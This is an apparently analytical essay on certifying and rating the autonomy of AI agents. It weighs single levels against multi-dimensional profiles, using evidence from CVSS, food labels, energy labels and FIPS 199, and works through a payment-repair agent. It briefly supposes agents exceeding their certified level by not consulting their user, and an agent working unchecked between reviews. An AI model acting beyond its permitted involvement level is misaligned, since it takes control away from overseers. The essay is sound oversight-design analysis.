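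Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which would state the maximum level at which an agent can operate with a given model, prompts, tools and environment. A developer would give an outside body, such as METR or the UK AI Security Institute, a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level. The outside body would run its own private tests, then either issue the certificate or ask for changes. The developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent a new tool or moving it to a new environment, though minor changes might get a quicker review.

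Other developers and agents could read the certificate. Someone combining several agents could see, for example, that a team of only level 1 agents would just wait for instructions. Testers could focus on long-term planning in agents certified at levels 4 and 5, and on how agents at levels 2 and 3 ask for feedback.

A level 3 certificate would assure a buyer that, in the tested setup, the agent involves its user at least as much as level 3 requires. It would not show that the user gives good advice, that the agent does its job well, or that its tools can't do much damage.

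Even the assurance about user involvement would be limited, because tests can catch an agent exceeding its level but can't prove that it never will. If an agent consults its user whenever it should in all 300 test runs, the tester can be 95% confident only that it would fail to in less than about 1% of runs. A company that runs the agent 10,000 times a month could still see up to about 100 failures, or more if its work differs from the tests.

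People may also read too much into a certificate. Feng and colleagues compare theirs to website security certificates, which many browsers have indicated with a padlock. The padlock means only that the connection is secure. In a survey of 1,880 people (von Zezschwitz 2022, *It builds trust with the customers*), 89% had misconceptions about the padlock, and people often took it as a sign that the website itself was trustworthy. The security company Bitdefender reported that most phishing sites now have secure connections too, and that Google was replacing the padlock in Chrome. A buyer could similarly take "certified level 2" to mean "safe", so a certificate should state prominently what it doesn't cover.

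### Measuring only user involvement

Defenders of levels can answer many critics by narrowing what the scale measures. If autonomy means only user involvement, as it does for Feng and colleagues, the scale doesn't need to include what an agent can access.

This answers the objection that levels mix unrelated properties, provided that the scale measures only one thing. User involvement is close to a single property, but parts of it can fall at different levels. For example, an agent might plan all its own work but need approval for every action. Its planning fits level 4, where the user has no part in the plan, but approval before every action is typical of level 1. A scale based only on the share of actions that need approval would avoid this problem but give the reader less information.

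Defining the level narrowly also means accepting that it can't measure risk by itself. Hsu and colleagues point out that, judged only by its actions, a fully autonomous agent that can only read is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for someone to approve with one click. Ranking the two by user involvement puts the less risky one at the higher level. Anyone assessing risk therefore needs a profile that combines the level with other measures.

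People may treat a narrow score as a measure of risk even when its publisher tells them not to. Security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, which maintains the system, states that the score doesn't measure risk, because risk also depends on factors like possible financial losses and injuries. But companies often use it as a risk rating, according to earlier research cited in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023).

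### What profiles cost

CVSS also shows how hard it is to rate several properties. An analyst rates each flaw on eight metrics, such as whether an attack needs a user to do something, and a formula turns the ratings into a score. Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users and found inconsistent ratings on three of the metrics, even for common types of flaw. Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same flaws again, and 68% put at least one flaw in a different severity category. Each person rated four flaws, so if the changes were independent, the chance of a change was about 25% per flaw (1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.68).

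The work can also be tiring. In a preliminary survey, each expert made 80 ratings to score ten flaws, and several reported feeling depleted afterwards. In the main survey, 85% of users called CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful. Participants weren't asked to judge severity directly on a single scale, which might have been just as inconsistent.

Profiles also give sellers more room for selective reporting. If two agents have incomparable profiles, each seller can truthfully advertise a dimension on which its agent is more restricted. Requiring everyone to publish the same full set of ratings would make this harder. Hsu and colleagues require a profile to list prohibited actions and the uses it doesn't cover, and they treat claims without evidence as unprofiled. They acknowledge that companies will still want favourable ratings, and propose trials to test whether these safeguards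 are enough. A single level creates a similar incentive, since a seller whose agent is near the boundary between two levels will argue for the more convenient one.

A reader who has to choose one agent from a set of profiles must decide how much each rating matters. One manager may care most about access and another about running time, so they may choose different agents without explaining why. A composite index at least has published weights that others can criticise. The managers may have good reasons to differ, for instance if one runs a payment system and the other a test laboratory. They could make those reasons easier to check by writing down their priorities before they see the profiles.

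### One label or several

Experiments with food labels have compared a single grade with separate ratings. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Front of Pack Labels* (Packer, Russell and colleagues, 2021) asked 4,504 British adults to rank sets of three products by healthiness, first without labels and then with one of four types of label or none. Participants gained a point for each of five kinds of food if their ranking became correct, and lost a point if it became incorrect.

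| Label | What it shows | Average gain over no label | Had enough information to rank pizzas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutri-Score | One grade from A to E | 2.1 | 59% |
| Traffic lights | A colour for each of several nutrients | 1.7 | 85% |
| Warnings | Each nutrient that is too high | 1.4 | 35% |
| Tick | Whether the product is a healthy choice | 0.1 | 10% |

The single grade did slightly better than the traffic lights, although far fewer people who saw it felt that they had enough information. Participants' confidence in a profile is therefore weak evidence that they understand it better. The grade may also have helped less educated participants more than others. In the less educated group, 92% ranked the pizzas correctly with the grade and 83% with traffic lights, while more educated participants did about equally well with both. However, the traffic lights did slightly better in the less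 educated group for yoghurt and cereal, and Packer and colleagues did not test these differences statistically.

The task favoured a single grade because the researchers set the correct order using a model that combines several nutrients into one score. Someone trying to eat less salt would need the separate rating for salt, and the experiment didn't test that use.

A larger experiment gave a similar result. Egnell, Talati and colleagues (2020), in *Objective understanding of the Nutri-score front-of-pack label by European consumers*, tested five labels on 12,391 people in 12 countries. The odds of a greater improvement in ranking foods were 3.23 times as high with the single grade as with a label that only lists amounts, and 1.68 times as high with traffic lights. The labels differed less in how they affected which foods people said they would buy. *Consumers’ food choices, understanding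 and perceptions*, a Belgian study, found no significant difference between labels in people's choices, but it cites a French trial with about 12,000 people in which the single grade led to the healthiest shopping baskets.

A grade can mislead when it measures something slightly different from what the reader wants to know. The European Union's energy label for televisions graded power use relative to screen size. Suppose a small television has a screen of 50 square decimetres and uses 1 watt per square decimetre, while a large one has a screen of 100 square decimetres and uses 0.8 watts per square decimetre. The large one may get the better grade even though it uses 80 watts and the small one uses 50.

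*Desired and Undesired Effects of Energy Labels* (Waechter, Sütterlin and Siegrist, 2015) tracked the eye movements of 117 people as they chose a television and a freezer. Some had to choose for a person who wanted to use as little energy as possible. Without the label, these participants looked at the televisions' annual consumption more often than at their efficiency grade (14% of glances against 8%). With the label, they looked at the two about equally (16% and 17%). The television with the lowest consumption was chosen by 14 of 29 participants with the label and 10 of 30 without it. The difference wasn't significant, but the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm.

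None of these experiments involved AI agents, but they suggest that a single level helps most when it measures what the reader wants to know. For a security team, a level based on user involvement could work like the television's efficiency grade and draw attention away from what the agent can access.

### Three compromises for one agent

Suppose a company has an agent that repairs its payment software. Every night, the agent works for eight hours through a fixed list of bugs, editing and testing a copy of the code. An engineer reviews the changes in the morning, and a release system publishes the approved ones. If the live payment service crashes, the agent can restart it without asking. An engineer on call deals with any failure the agent can't fix. Engineers write the outage notices to customers and ask the agent for suggestions.

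The company could describe this agent in three ways, using the five user-role levels of Feng and colleagues for the first two.

| Compromise | Published rating |
|---|---|
| A headline level with a profile | Level 4; action scope high, permissions medium, duration medium, goal latitude low, fallback responsibility low |
| A level for each function | Editing and testing 5, releasing changes 4, restarting the service 5, writing notices 1 |
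| The highest rating on any dimension | High, because of action scope |

A manager who reads only the headline learns that the agent plans its own work but needs someone to approve important steps. They will miss the details in the profile, which show that the agent works for hours without review and can reach something sensitive. Software can use these details even if people don't read them. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, an agent's credential refers to its profile, so a payments platform can check what the agent may do before accepting its requests.

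The list of functions is most useful to the engineer on call, who can see from it that the agent may restart the live service at night but can't release new code. The list doesn't show how long the agent works between reviews, and it would be long for an agent with 50 functions.

A risk committee that sees the single "high" rating knows to examine the agent closely, and nobody can offset the live access with low ratings elsewhere. US federal agencies use a similar rule for their information systems. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* defines low, moderate and high impact for confidentiality, integrity and availability. As Clayton State University's *FIPS 199* explains, the highest of the three ratings becomes the rating for the whole system. Under this rule, 19 of the 27 possible combinations come out as high, seven as moderate and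 only one as low.

The compromises also respond differently when the company changes the agent.

| Change | Headline and profile | Level for each function | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews every three days instead of every morning | Still level 4, but duration rises to high | No change | Still high |
| Engineers restart the service, and the agent loses live access | Still level 4, but action scope falls to medium | Restarting drops off the list | Falls to medium |

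The longer runs appear only in the profile. The highest rating can't rise further, so a committee that reviews agents only when that rating changes would not notice that this one now works unchecked for three days. The company could avoid this by keeping the highest rating as the trigger for a first review and requiring another whenever any rating in the profile rises.
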